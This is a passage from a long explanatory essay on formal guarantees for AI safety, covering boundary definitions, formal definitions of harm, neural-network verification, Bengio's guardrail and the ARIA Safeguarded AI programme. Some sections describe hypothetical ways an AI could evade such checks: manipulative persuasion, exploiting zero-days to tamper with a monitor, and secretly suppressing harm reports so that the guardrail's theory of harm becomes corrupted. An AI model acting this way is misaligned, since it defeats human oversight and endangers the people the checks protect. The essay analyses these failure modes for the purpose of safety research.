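Together, A and P form an approximate Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that once you know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside doesn't help you predict the inside. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames similarly divide an agent from its environment, but don't split the agent into viscera and boundary.

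Critch calls a failure of this separation infiltration. For a single step in time, it is

I(V<sub>t+1</sub>, A<sub>t+1</sub> ; E<sub>t</sub> | V<sub>t</sub>, A<sub>t</sub>, P<sub>t</sub>)

Here I stands for conditional mutual information. Infiltration measures, in bits, how much knowing the environment would improve an observer's prediction of a person's insides and actions at the next moment, if the observer already knew everything about the person's current insides, actions and perceptions.

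Suppose a coin toss decides whether a lamp lights up, and a person raises an arm whenever they see the light. Once the light has reached their eyes, it is part of P, so also knowing the coin's result doesn't help an observer predict whether the arm will move, and infiltration is 0. Now suppose the coin instead triggers a magnetic pulse that jerks the arm up without the person first sensing anything. The observer can only guess whether the arm will move unless they know the coin's result, so infiltration is 1 bit. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, an explanation of Critch's work, defines a boundary violation as infiltration of this kind.

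The measure counts information rather than damage, so if a lethal gas is certain to leak, infiltration is 0 because observing the leak adds no information. Critch's full definition of a living system covers this case by requiring the system to keep following a decision rule, which a dead person no longer does. The rule gives probabilities for the system's next state and actions based on V, A and P, and the system must also act so that it can continue to follow the rule.

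Real boundaries also leak constantly, as when someone breathes in a virus, so people have to decide how much infiltration to allow. They also have to locate the boundaries. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* gives the example of a grasshopper that may jump left or right. If the model's variables describe small regions of space and time, no fixed set of them contains exactly the grasshopper whichever way it jumps. Demski no longer endorses this criticism, and one reply is that a Markov blanket doesn't have to consist of fixed regions. Davidad mainly expects people to help identify the boundaries when they build the world model.

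### Surgery, clean water and persuasion

Kolly and Segerie report that davidad expects a ban on boundary violations to protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which grows inside the boundary. The ban works as intended against an AI's plan to release a virus, because the virus gets into people's bodies in a way they cannot control.

Surgery is a harder case. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad describes a patient who agrees to have a tumour cut out. An overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the surgeon. Critch suggests that crossing a boundary is not a violation if it respects the other party's decision rule, as when two single-celled organisms both open up to exchange DNA. Davidad would like to use rules of this kind, which he calls boundary protocols, but doesn't yet see how to work out the maths. A commenter asks about other borderline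 cases, such as euthanasia, or how much alcohol one person may serve another.

Some harms don't cross a boundary. An AI could divert a town's only river without touching anybody. Davidad accepts that the specification will need separate conditions for things like clean water and clean air, and hopes the list will be short.

Persuasion is a more serious problem. An AI that talks people into a disaster acts through their eyes and ears, so infiltration is 0. One commenter points out that closing every side channel doesn't help much if an attacker can get in through the senses.

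When another commenter asked about AI that drives people insane with propaganda, davidad replied that the most capable AI would only be allowed to argue that its plan meets the specification. People would settle the specification beforehand, with help from assistants no smarter than humans. The deployed policy could still produce manipulative messages, so davidad adds a penalty if events diverge from what would have happened without the AI, and a world model that treats human decisions as largely unpredictable. Because the AI cannot predict people well enough to steer them reliably back to their expected path, its best way to avoid the penalty is to leave them alone.

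The commenter asked how anyone would define this divergence, since anything useful an AI does will indirectly change many lives. Treating people as unpredictable also creates a dilemma. If the model allows any message to make people do anything, the worst case of every message is a disaster, and the AI has to stay silent. If the model instead assumes that people's behaviour doesn't depend on what the AI says, a manipulative speech will pass the safety check just as a weather report would.

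Restricting what the AI can say avoids the dilemma. Dalrymple gives the example of robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or permanently altering buildings, and that talk to people only through a highly structured script. He thinks people can probably specify such a task without paralysing the AI, though he considers paralysis the most likely way for the plan to fail. He accepts that a task like this would not be enough to end the acute risk period.

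### Code with a flaw that nobody has found

Even a condition that takes one sentence to write can be very hard to check. A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's explanation wanted an AI that doesn't tamper with a screen showing which Python programs are running on a computer. But the AI might submit a program that exploits a zero-day, a security flaw the computer's makers don't know about. To rule this out, it seems that the world model would have to include every such flaw, or people would have to formally verify all the software and hardware. The commenter doubted that this was compatible with davidad's estimate that the whole world model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

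Another commenter replied that the model can reject any program it cannot show to be harmless, so it doesn't need to recognise the flaws. They added that training can penalise the AI for proposing such programs, which should push it towards simpler code. The first commenter agreed that checking one action is easier than proving that a computer has no flaws, but still didn't expect such a guarantee soon for an AI that does useful work. A later reviewer of the explanation found the objection convincing, and understood that davidad would require everything on the computer to be formally verified.

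The reply is right that a cautious checker doesn't need a list of flaws, since it could accept only programs in a restricted language with no command that affects the display. This shrinks the problem, but the operating system has to enforce the restriction, and a flaw there could let a program affect the display despite the proof. People would still have to verify at least the part of the operating system that enforces the restriction. Davidad himself expects most of the difficulty of specifying a catastrophe to come from connecting ordinary concepts with the physical mechanisms that an AI can influence, and the display is a small example of this.

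### Keeping every plausible reading of harm

Bengio would let people state what counts as harm in ordinary language and have the AI learn what the statement might mean. He and his colleagues represent harm as a variable H that is 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. The statement can have different meanings under different theories that fit the data, so the posterior covers possible meanings of harm as well as accounts of how the world works.

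Suppose the city says that the water must not poison anyone. "Poison" could mean raising the lead in someone's blood to the level at which doctors treat it, or it could mean causing any lasting rise. If an additive has a 0.1% chance of doing the first and a 50% chance of doing the second, an AI that had settled on the first meaning would approve it. Under Bengio's rule, the AI would reject the additive as long as the second meaning remained plausible.

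This is an advantage over a single formal definition, because the AI doesn't have to commit to one wording that may be wrong. But as with theories about the world, each extra reading can block more actions, and a reading that is left out gives no protection.

The AI also needs evidence about which reading people mean, and measurements of the water can't supply it. People could label examples as harmful or harmless, but Bengio and colleagues consider it impractical to label enough of them by hand. They mention that a language model could judge which states are harmful, "perhaps unreliably". If the language model systematically overlooks some kind of harm, more of its judgments will only make the AI more confident in the wrong reading. Bengio has proposed instead teaching the AI to turn sentences into formal variables, with a probability for each possible translation, but he hasn't yet shown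 that this works.

### When the record of harm is false

If the AI learns about harm from records, an agent may be able to get around the guardrail by changing those records. To describe this, Bengio and colleagues divide the state of the world into a record of harm and everything else. The record is accurate except in a few states that are hard to reach. An agent can try to bring about one of those states, where people are harmed but the record doesn't show it.

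In the earlier example of the clinics, one theory defined harm as people being poisoned and the other as a clinic reporting a poisoning. Suppose the two theories are equally probable when an AI secretly cuts off the reports, and that the water then poisons somebody on half of all days. The first theory gives each day without a report a probability of 1/2, and the second gives it a probability of 1. After eight such days, the first theory's probability has fallen to 1/257, or about 0.4%. If the cut-off α is 0.5%, the first theory no longer counts as plausible, and the AI counts something as harm only if a clinic reports it.

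The theorem that keeps the true theory in the set doesn't prevent this, because it keeps whichever theory generates the data. Once the records are false, the theory about reports is the one that generates the data. The guardrail therefore depends on stopping the first attempt at tampering.

In davidad's plan, the policy learns inside the world model, where the specification refers to what happens to the modelled people rather than to records about them. During training, the policy therefore has no incentive to disable modelled sensors or falsify records, provided that the model represents the people who could be harmed and what harms them.

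### What it means to harm someone

Bengio and colleagues don't choose a definition of harm, but they cite two formal proposals. Both develop what *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* calls the counterfactual comparative account, under which a decision harms a person if and only if they would have been better off without it.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a quantity. In a simplified form, the harm of an action a is

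harm(a) = E[max(0, U<sub>default</sub> − U<sub>a</sub>)]

where U<sub>a</sub> is how well things go if the AI takes the action, and U<sub>default</sub> is how well they would have gone under a default action in the same circumstances. The maximum with 0 stops one person's gain from cancelling another's loss.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives an example that is a problem for the simple comparison. A military drone misidentifies a refugee camp as a rebel base and bombs it. The rebels were about to kill the refugees anyway, so the refugees would not have been better off without the bombing, yet most people would say that the drone harmed them.

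Beckers and colleagues therefore use a more careful definition of cause. An action, rather than an alternative, causes an outcome if taking the alternative would have changed the outcome while certain other facts stayed as they actually were. Here, one of those facts is that the rebels killed nobody. If we keep that fixed and take away the bombing, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths. An event is harmful if it causes someone's utility to fall below a default level. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same researchers, uses this definition of cause to measure how much harm an event does.

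Richens and colleagues object that this definition is too permissive. They agree that a harmful action must cause a bad outcome, but don't think causing one is enough to make an action harmful.

The counterfactual comparison has another problem when there are more than two options. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example with three hypothetical ways to deal with latent tuberculosis, and scores the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

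| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | Death (1), for 1/6 of patients | Latent tuberculosis (4), for 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), for 1/2 | Cure with side effects (5), for 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), for 5/6 | Cure without side effects (6), for 1/6 |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help at least half of patients and harm at most half. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. A doctor who switches treatments whenever the new one helps at least as many patients as it harms could therefore end up prescribing weak antibiotics, which leave between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients worse off than no treatment would.

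Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful if it lowers expected utility. With these scores, all three treatments have an expected utility of 3.5, and under this definition no choice of scores can produce a circle. The circle comes from counting how many patients lose without weighing how much they lose. A safety specification can also avoid the circle by always comparing actions with the same do-nothing baseline.

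Even with a fixed baseline, the trial in the example can't determine how many patients strong antibiotics harm. It shows how many patients do well under each treatment, but not how the same patient would have done under the other one. The results are compatible with strong antibiotics harming anywhere from 1/3 to 1/2 of patients. Two world models could therefore both match the trial and still imply different rates of harm. This ambiguity affects the paired runs of the world model in Dalrymple's first Safeguarded AI thesis.

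### Who decides

Both definitions also need a default to compare outcomes with, and people may disagree about what it should be. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain. Whether this harms the patient depends on if we compare death with continued suffering or with a healthy life. They consider it an advantage that their definition makes the disagreement explicit. But data can't settle the disagreement, and Bengio's posterior over readings of harm doesn't help much if no reading is correct. Data also can't settle how much risk is acceptable, especially when some people take the risk and others get the benefit.

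Davidad would let each group of stakeholders supply its own specification, and even its own world model, and then use Nash bargaining to choose a policy. This method picks the policy with the highest product of the groups' gains over a baseline. If three policies offer two groups gains of 8 and 1, 4 and 4, or 1 and 9, the products are 8, 16 and 9, so the second policy is chosen. The third has the highest total gain, but one group would gain only 1 from it.

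For the baseline, davidad imagines a randomly chosen stakeholder picking from the policies that leave nobody worse off than they would be without superintelligence. Kolly and Segerie ask who the stakeholders would be (such as countries, religions, companies or future generations) and how much weight each would get. Davidad suggests that citizens' assemblies or elected representatives could take part, but he leaves these questions open.

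A commenter objected that two fanatics could veto everything. Suppose each believes that heretics must not prosper, and everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. Any policy that improves somebody's life then makes things worse by at least one fanatic's standards, so it fails the requirement that nobody be left worse off. The bargaining could exclude wishes about how badly other people should fare, but somebody would have to decide which wishes to exclude before it began.

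## Can the proofs and probabilities be computed?

Even if the world model includes the real world and the safety specification forbids exactly what it should, both plans still require calculations. For davidad's plan, this means proving that a policy meets the specification everywhere in the model. For Bengio's, it means finding the plausible theory that gives a proposed action the highest chance of harm.

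Davidad's proposal lets the AI act only if there is no situation in which its policy fails, and Bengio's only if there is no plausible theory that should block the action. A search that finds no such situation or theory doesn't prove that none exists. Mathematicians can prove this for some policies, but it's unclear how far their methods scale. There is not yet a way to prove it for theories.

### Proving a limit on a neural network's output

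Most policies today are neural networks. In the most common design, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. For example, a tiny network might calculate the load on a battery's cable. Its input x runs from −1 (a large surplus of power on the grid) to 1 (a large shortage). One neuron computes a = max(0, x), the power the battery supplies, and the other computes b = max(0, −x), the power the battery absorbs. The load is a + b megawatts, and the cable can carry up to 1.5 megawatts.

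A verifier can start by bounding each neuron separately. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the load is at most 2. This doesn't prove that the cable is safe, because 2 is above the limit of 1.5. The bound is too high because it allows both neurons to be at 1 at the same time, which can't happen. Branch and bound tightens it by dividing the inputs into cases. If x is at least 0, then b is 0, and if x is at most 0, then a is 0. The load is at most 1 in both cases, and together they cover every input, so the cable is safe.

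A larger network may have many neurons that could be on or off. With 50 of them there are up to 2<sup>50</sup> cases, about a million billion, so verifiers try to get a better bound before they divide anything. One way is to bound each neuron by a straight line instead of a fixed number. For x between −1 and 1,

a ≤ (1 + x)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2

When we add the two lines, x cancels out and the load is at most 1, without any division into cases.

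*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the winning program, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds of this kind with branch and bound. The program's developers added a method for discarding parts of the input range already proven safe, which they say can cut both the size of the problem and the running time by more than half on one type of stability problem.

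Davidad likes this approach because a model-checker works on the whole network, not just the parts that people can interpret.

### What the verifiers had to prove in 2026

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 553 networks and 3,618 separate tasks.

| Network | Largest size | Inputs that may vary | What the tools had to prove |
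|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million parameters | From one pixel to all 150,528 input values | Small changes to a given image don't change its classification |
| Predictor of power flows on a grid | 680,000 | 22 to 402 | The predicted solution breaks the grid's limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| Small vision transformer | 76,000 | 3,072 | Changes of up to 1/255 in the pixel values don't change the classification |
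| Controller for a simplified drone | 275 | 6 | The drone is stable within a certain region |

The organisers set these tasks, but the tools didn't necessarily solve all of them. A tool scored nothing for a case it couldn't decide in time, so the largest network that anyone verified in this competition had at most 138 million parameters. The image classifier has been among the tasks since 2022, so this upper limit hasn't risen in four years. Large language models often have hundreds of billions of parameters, more than a thousand times as many.

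The property being proved matters more than the size of the network. A proof about the image classifier would show that small changes to one picture don't change its label, but the label could still be wrong. The drone task is much closer to what davidad needs, because it is about how a system behaves over time. But its network has only 275 parameters, and a small neural network stands in for the drone's laws of motion. The power-flow task sounds like the battery example, but its designers say that the changes in demand they allow don't exactly match physical laws.

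Vibecheck, the program that came second in 2026, is evidence that AI can help to build these tools. Its developers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. But a mistake in a verifier could let a dangerous policy pass, so the organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award only 10 for a right one. It would be safer if a verifier had to produce a certificate that a much simpler program could check.

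### Certificates that are hard to find

A Lyapunov function is a certificate that a system settles down. It gives each state a number that is 0 in the desired state and positive everywhere else, and that falls at every step until the system gets there. Suppose the frequency of the electricity grid is off by x, and supply and demand are out of balance by y. Each second, half of the frequency error remains and the imbalance adds to it, while half of the imbalance remains:

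new x = x/2 + y

new y = y/2

An obvious candidate is x² + y², but it doesn't work. From x = 1 and y = 1, the grid moves to x = 1.5 and y = 0.5, and the number rises from 2 to 2.5. The function x² + 4y² does work. It falls from 5 to 3.25 in the same step, and from any state it falls by

¾(x − ⅔y)² + (5/3)y²

which is positive unless x and y are both 0. Finding the 4 takes some theory or trial and error, but anyone who knows school algebra can confirm the result. The proof covers infinitely many starting points, and nobody has to simulate any of them.

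If chance plays a part, the number only has to fall on average, which makes it a supermartingale. The earlier function, which never rises on average, limited the chance of a blackout. A "reach-avoid" supermartingale also proves that the system gets where it should. Suppose the number is never negative, starts at 1, is at least 100 in every blackout state, and falls on average by at least some fixed amount per step until the grid is back to normal. Then the grid has at least a 99% chance of returning to normal without a blackout.

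Nobody can write such a function by hand for a complicated system, but developers can train a neural network to be one. They train it on a sample of states, and a verifier then searches for a state where the network's output doesn't fall as it should. Developers add that state to the training data and repeat the process until the verifier can prove that no such state is left. The network is then a valid certificate. Checking a certificate is much easier than finding one, but it may still take a lot of computation because it requires a proof about a neural network.

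Ammann's 2026 thesis relies heavily on these learned certificates. She writes that an ordinary proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable. Delgrange is more cautious about the certificates. He points out that current methods either need an accurate model of whatever matters for safety, need the full dynamics to be known and differentiable, or don't scale to large problems.

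Scale is a problem because the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of variables. If we divide each variable's range into 100 parts, a system with six variables has 10<sup>12</sup> cells, and one with 402 has 10<sup>804</sup>. Good bounds let a verifier check huge groups of cells at once, but how well this works depends on the system.

One remedy is to prove things about parts of a system and then combine the proofs. A grid with 300 variables might consist of 50 regions with six variables each. Engineers could verify each region assuming that its neighbours keep power exchanges within agreed limits, then verify that every region keeps to those limits. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this but note that some AI components have no formal specification of their own. For example, nobody can define mathematically what a car's camera should recognise as a pedestrian. They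 mention techniques that derive conditions for these components from the specification of the whole system. They also suggest replacing some neural networks with ordinary programs that an AI writes, because these are easier to verify.

### Undecidable does not mean unprovable

A common objection is that computer scientists have proved this kind of checking impossible. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Henry Rice later extended this to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or that none have. So no verifier can give the right answer about the safety of every possible policy.

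A verifier can approve only the policies it can prove safe and reject all the others, including some that are safe, so it doesn't need to be able to decide whether any given policy is safe. The compiler for the programming language Rust works this way. It rejects some programs that would never misuse memory, because it can't establish that they won't, and programmers rewrite them. Developers who can't verify one policy can likewise train another that is easier to verify. They need only one policy that is both useful and provably safe, and Turing's and Rice's theorems don't rule one out.

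The theorems also don't apply to many of the systems in question. A fixed network of neurons like those in the cable example has only finitely many combinations of neurons that are on or off. Kaulen and colleagues' report describes a verifier, PyRAT, that will always reach the right answer for such networks if it has enough time, but that may be longer than anyone can wait. Putting a time limit on the policy's deployment similarly avoids the theorems, because a run with a fixed number of steps must end.

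Undecidability becomes a practical concern if the AI writes and runs its own programs, because a proof about the AI would then have to cover every program it might write. Developers could instead require a separate proof for each program before it runs. The AI could not then run any program that nobody had proved safe in time, and how much this would limit the AI depends on the task.

### Training a network to find theories

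Bengio's guardrail needs the probability of each theory H given the data D. By Bayes' rule,

P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / P(D)

For any single theory, a computer can in principle calculate the numerator, the theory's score.

 The denominator is the sum of the scores of all the theories, and there are far too many of them to add up.

Bengio therefore proposes amortized inference, in which a neural network learns to estimate the probabilities directly. Training takes a lot of computation, but the trained network can then answer many questions with little more. Older methods estimate probabilities by moving from theory to theory and recording how often they visit each one. He expects a network to be much more efficient, because it can exploit regularities and generalise to theories it hasn't considered.

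One way to train such a network is to draw theories from it and compare its probabilities with their scores. If one theory has ten times the score of another, it should have ten times the probability. In the water example, suppose the breakdown, lingering and lead theories have scores in the ratio 90 to 9 to 1, but the network gives them probabilities of about 0.909, 0.091 and one in a million. Nearly every draw produces the breakdown or lingering theory. Their probabilities are in the ratio 10 to 1, the same as their scores, so comparing them doesn't reveal that the lead theory's probability is far too low.

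If somebody suggests the lead theory, the network's mistake is obvious. The lead theory's score is a ninth of the lingering theory's, but the network assigns it a probability about 91,000 times lower.

A network that has already learned the lead theory can find it faster if it draws theories on the assumption that the action does harm, as Bengio wants to train it to do. With the correct probabilities, the lead theory makes up only 1% of ordinary draws but about 85% of draws made on that assumption. The difference matters a great deal when the cut-off for plausible theories is very low. With the cut-off of 4 × 10<sup>−32</sup> from the earlier example, a computer that made a billion ordinary draws per second would take roughly 800 trillion years, on average, to draw a theory that only just qualified.

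The directed search doesn't help if the network has missed the theory. The branch-and-bound proof that Bengio would prefer could settle the matter, but it is hard to get. Suppose the best known theory takes 100 bits to describe and gave each of 1,000 observations a probability of one half. Its score is 2<sup>−100</sup> × 2<sup>−1,000</sup> = 2<sup>−1,100</sup>. All the theories whose descriptions start with the same k bits have a combined prior of about 2<sup>−k</sup>, and for all we know, one of them predicted every observation with certainty. We therefore can't dismiss the group until k is above 1,100, and when k is 1,100 there are already 2<sup>1,100</sup> groups. Branch and bound could work only with a much tighter limit on how well a group of theories can fit the data.

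Calculating a single score can also be too hard. Bengio gives the example of quantum physics, which has short laws but equations that nobody can solve exactly for more than a few atoms. Chemists use approximations instead, and an AI would have to as well. A theory's approximate predictions could then be wrong about harm even if the theory were true.

### What more computing power promises

Bengio's estimates should approach the correct probabilities as computing power grows, but an operator has to decide about the additive with the computers available today.

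Suppose each training step has a one in ten million chance of finding the lead theory. After a million steps, there is about a 90% chance that training has not found it. In that case, the highest estimated chance of harm would have stayed at 0.002 and would look settled, but it would jump to 0.6 once training found the theory. After 30 million steps, the chance of still having missed the theory would be down to 5%. In practice, nobody can do this calculation, because nobody knows how hard an undiscovered theory is to find.

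Running out of time is less dangerous for a verifier than for Bengio's search, because a policy stays switched off if the verifier hasn't proved anything about it in time. Bengio's search still returns an answer, which may be far too optimistic. Designers could make the guardrail block every action until the search has been thorough enough, but they would first need a reliable way to tell when it has.

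### Would vast amounts of AI labour be enough?

The critic who thought that a world model would need nearly as much intelligence as the AI it checks also thought it very likely that nobody could build an interpretable one that predicts the world well enough, even with vast amounts of AI labour. The critic was less certain about the proofs but thought they probably wouldn't work either. Detailed simulations are usually too slow to run on many inputs, and if we can't run a model, it is hard to see how we could prove anything about what it predicts.

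The opposing commenter agreed that the proofs would be hard but disagreed that they would be unworkable, because engineers already verify some software that runs in complicated surroundings, and AI could make this much easier. They also conceded that even if we had a detailed model of the human body, we couldn't use it for this kind of reasoning on a large scale today.

The critic's argument about speed is too general. It probably holds for the most ambitious models but not for many engineered systems. With the Lyapunov function for the grid, we can prove something about infinitely many runs without simulating any of them. This works because the grid's equations are simple, and a detailed simulation of a body or an economy may have no comparable shortcut.

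AI has become much more capable since that exchange. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, working alone, rebuilt a 16,000-line software toolkit, a job that would have taken engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. She adds that people's ability to check such software hasn't improved as quickly, but AI could also do much of the checking. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed training an AI to translate mathematics from ordinary language into a formal one and prove the results, using each successful proof as further training data. Later that year, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, after people had translated them into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

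AlphaProof's success is evidence that formal proofs won't always depend on a few human experts. It is weaker evidence that AI can prove a given policy safe. Competition organisers choose problems they know people can solve, and a mathematician who can't prove one conjecture can turn to another. But a verifier has to settle a particular claim about a particular policy, and the claim may be false. Also, theorems that interest mathematicians often have proofs that rest on a few ideas. A trained network's parameters result from many small adjustments, so the shortest proof about them may be an enormous list of cases.

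A proof about a physical system also has to account for the computer that runs it, because computers round the exact numbers that mathematicians use. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it satisfied the conditions to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample had to meet the conditions with no tolerance to overturn another tool's proof. This made the results reproducible, but a borderline case might still give a different result on another computer. Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a stricter limit, such as 1.4 megawatts for a cable that can carry 1.5. They would still need evidence from outside mathematics that the cable can carry 1.5.

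### Does the search contain the whole problem?

The commenter who summarized davidad's plan with the two strawberries objected that finding the right policy essentially means building and aligning an artificial general intelligence. A critic of a related plan argued similarly that if developers divide an AI into separate services, either none of the services is intelligent enough to matter, or one of them is and has to be aligned.

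Davidad replied that in his plan the planner would be the part with enough general intelligence, and that the formal specifications and model-checking would point it at the right objective. He accepted that this avoids the problem of building an AI to which humanity would gladly defer forever. He described the plan as a compromise, or a contingency in case time is short and research on the harder problem hasn't progressed far enough.

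Another commenter thought the central problem was instead how to build a system that gains the understanding an impressive task requires, beyond what people already have, without killing them. The system would presumably gain that understanding while building the world model, before there was any policy to verify. Davidad answered that this stage would mostly consolidate known science.

He also doesn't expect the AI systems that help with the proofs to be able to do much damage, because speeding up a checker is a poor way for them to coordinate with one another or seek power. Dalrymple and colleagues would further restrict a theorem-proving AI by training it only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a proof checker.

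These precautions are convincing for the AI that searches for proofs, but the planner can't be kept ignorant in the same way. It has to train in a detailed model of the world and be capable enough to end the acute risk period. A proof that its policy is safe would make its motives irrelevant, but the proof would have to cover a network far larger than any in the 2026 competition and a task far more complicated than steadying a drone. Using a less intelligent AI might not help much. A later reviewer of the plan pointed out that it isn't clear that proving things about GPT-4 is much easier than proving them about a much smarter system.

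If the proof failed, the developers would have a powerful planner that they couldn't show to be safe, and they would have to keep anyone else from running it.

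## What have attempts to build such systems achieved?

Nobody has verified an AI anywhere near as capable as the planner in davidad's plan. The best precedent is HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber-Military Systems), a programme that protected ordinary vehicle software from hackers. DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, ran it to find out whether mathematical proofs could make drones, helicopters and cars much harder to hack. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes what the researchers proved and what happened when professional attackers tried to break in.

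### A drone that attackers couldn't take over

The red team had no physical access to the vehicles, but it had all the source code and design documents. Everyone assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Before the researchers changed anything, the red team spent six weeks looking for weaknesses and found serious ones in every vehicle. It could take control of a small quadcopter in mid-flight by ordering it to ignore its operator and crashing the operator's computer.

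The researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software and proved three things about the new version:

- It never misuses memory, which rules out a large family of common attacks.
- It ignores every message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials.
- If a valid message reaches the quadcopter, the motor controller eventually acts on it. (An attacker can still jam the radio so that no message arrives.)

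The red team spent another six weeks on this version and couldn't break in.

In the second phase, the researchers added software that nobody had verified, because few manufacturers can replace everything on a vehicle. One of the quadcopter's computers now ran two separate compartments, one with the verified code for talking to the ground and the other with the Linux operating system and a camera program. The red team got full administrator control of the Linux compartment and launched an attack from it during a flight. They destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

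Boeing's engineers set up the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots, in a similar way. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled. In the third phase, the engineers also added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides the other software to keep the aircraft inside an agreed area. Malware could not make the helicopter leave the area, whether a maintenance worker loaded it or it arrived already installed on a camera. Davidad's backup controller also relies on a small verified component to limit what a large untrusted one can do.

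A failed attack is only a test, but this one complements the proofs because the attackers were free to look for mistakes in the assumptions. The comparison with the original quadcopter is limited evidence for the value of proofs, because the original had no security at all and a simple credential check might have prevented the hijacking. The red team had no carefully built but unverified quadcopter to attack for comparison. The published account also comes from people close to the programme, which Fisher led.

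The proofs also covered much less than an AI safety specification would. They were about memory, messages and the boundary of the area where the aircraft was permitted to fly, and none showed that it wouldn't hit somebody inside that area.

### What the seL4 proof covers

A microkernel called seL4 separated the two compartments. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls, among other things, which parts of memory each program can use. Klein, Andronick and colleagues proved in *seL4* that the kernel's C code always behaves as an abstract description of the kernel allows.

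The abstract description leaves some choices open. For example, it lets the kernel run any program that is ready. A more detailed version specifies how the kernel chooses. The team first proved that the detailed version never does anything the abstract one forbids, then that the C code never does anything the detailed version forbids. The abstract description is therefore an overapproximation of the real code.

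The team treated the programs that run on the kernel in the same way. In their model, a program can change any memory it has access to, in any way. The proof therefore holds for every program that anyone might run, whether harmless, faulty or malicious. The team thus achieved safety in every modelled world for software that people actually use. They could do this because a program can affect the kernel in only a limited number of ways, all of which they could describe.

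The guarantee still has gaps. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts that are assumed to be correct: about 340 lines of low-level code for one type of processor, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the hardware. Some devices can write directly to memory and could overwrite the kernel, so engineers have to verify those devices' drivers or leave the devices out. A further proof shows that secrets don't leak through the channels in the hardware model, but the developers know that this model is incomplete. For instance, it leaves out what an attacker could learn from how long an operation takes.

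CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into a form closer to what a processor runs, and its author had proved that the translation preserves what a program does. In 2011, the computer scientist John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various C compilers, including a few in CompCert. Fisher and colleagues explain that CompCert's bugs were in a part that nobody had verified and in its model of the hardware. Regehr's group spent about six years of processor time on CompCert without finding in its verified core the kind of bug they had found in every other compiler they tested. Critics of guaranteed safe AI also expect errors in what its proofs take for granted, with a world model that is far harder to get right than a model of a processor.

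### What a proof costs

Designing and writing seL4 took about two and a half person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into research and tools that others could reuse. Klein and colleagues expected a similar kernel to need only about six. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, a million lines would take nearly 1,300 person-years if the work grew in proportion to the code, and it has usually grown faster.

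While proving that the C code matched the detailed version, the team found 160 bugs. Testing and other methods had caught only 16 of them.

Changing verified software can also take a lot of work. Adding one simple operation took a day of programming and less than a week of work on the proof. Another change affected less than 5% of the code, but verifying the software again took about a person-year because the change broke rules that much of the proof relied on. AI developers retrain their systems often, and each round of training can change every parameter, so proofs about neural networks would have to be largely automatic to keep up with these changes.

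### The plan for Safeguarded AI

The UK's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme started in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. It was meant to demonstrate the gatekeeper in a safety-critical industry, then use that success to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only with such a gatekeeper.

| Part of the programme | Plan in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
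| Theory and tools | Languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs | Continuing, with more money and a wider scope |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit to develop the AI side of the gatekeeper | Cancelled in November 2025 |
| Applications | Products protected by a gatekeeper, for example in energy, clinical trials and telecommunications | First projects continue to completion; the next round is now about cybersecurity |

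ARIA lists 22 theory projects, including one led by Vanessa Kosoy, who co-developed infra-Bayesianism. Their joint task is to write a dissertation-length definition of languages in which people and AI systems can describe a world model and prove things about it. According to the notes to a 2026 podcast with davidad, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, the definition is due in September 2026, and usable tools are expected by the end of 2027. The notes also mention Kolm, an early database for proofs.

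The applications have produced few measurable results. ARIA's programme page features SAILS, a project led by the start-up HASH to study the supply of medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses for AI. This is sensible groundwork, but not yet a working AI system with a guarantee, and ARIA reports no savings or faster deliveries from it.

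### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work

The cancelled £18 million award would have funded an organisation to train AI systems to use the programme's tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon gain many of the abilities the programme needed, making a dedicated team much less valuable. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues he would more likely than not reject every applicant. ARIA's technology chief suggested stopping at once, and davidad agreed.

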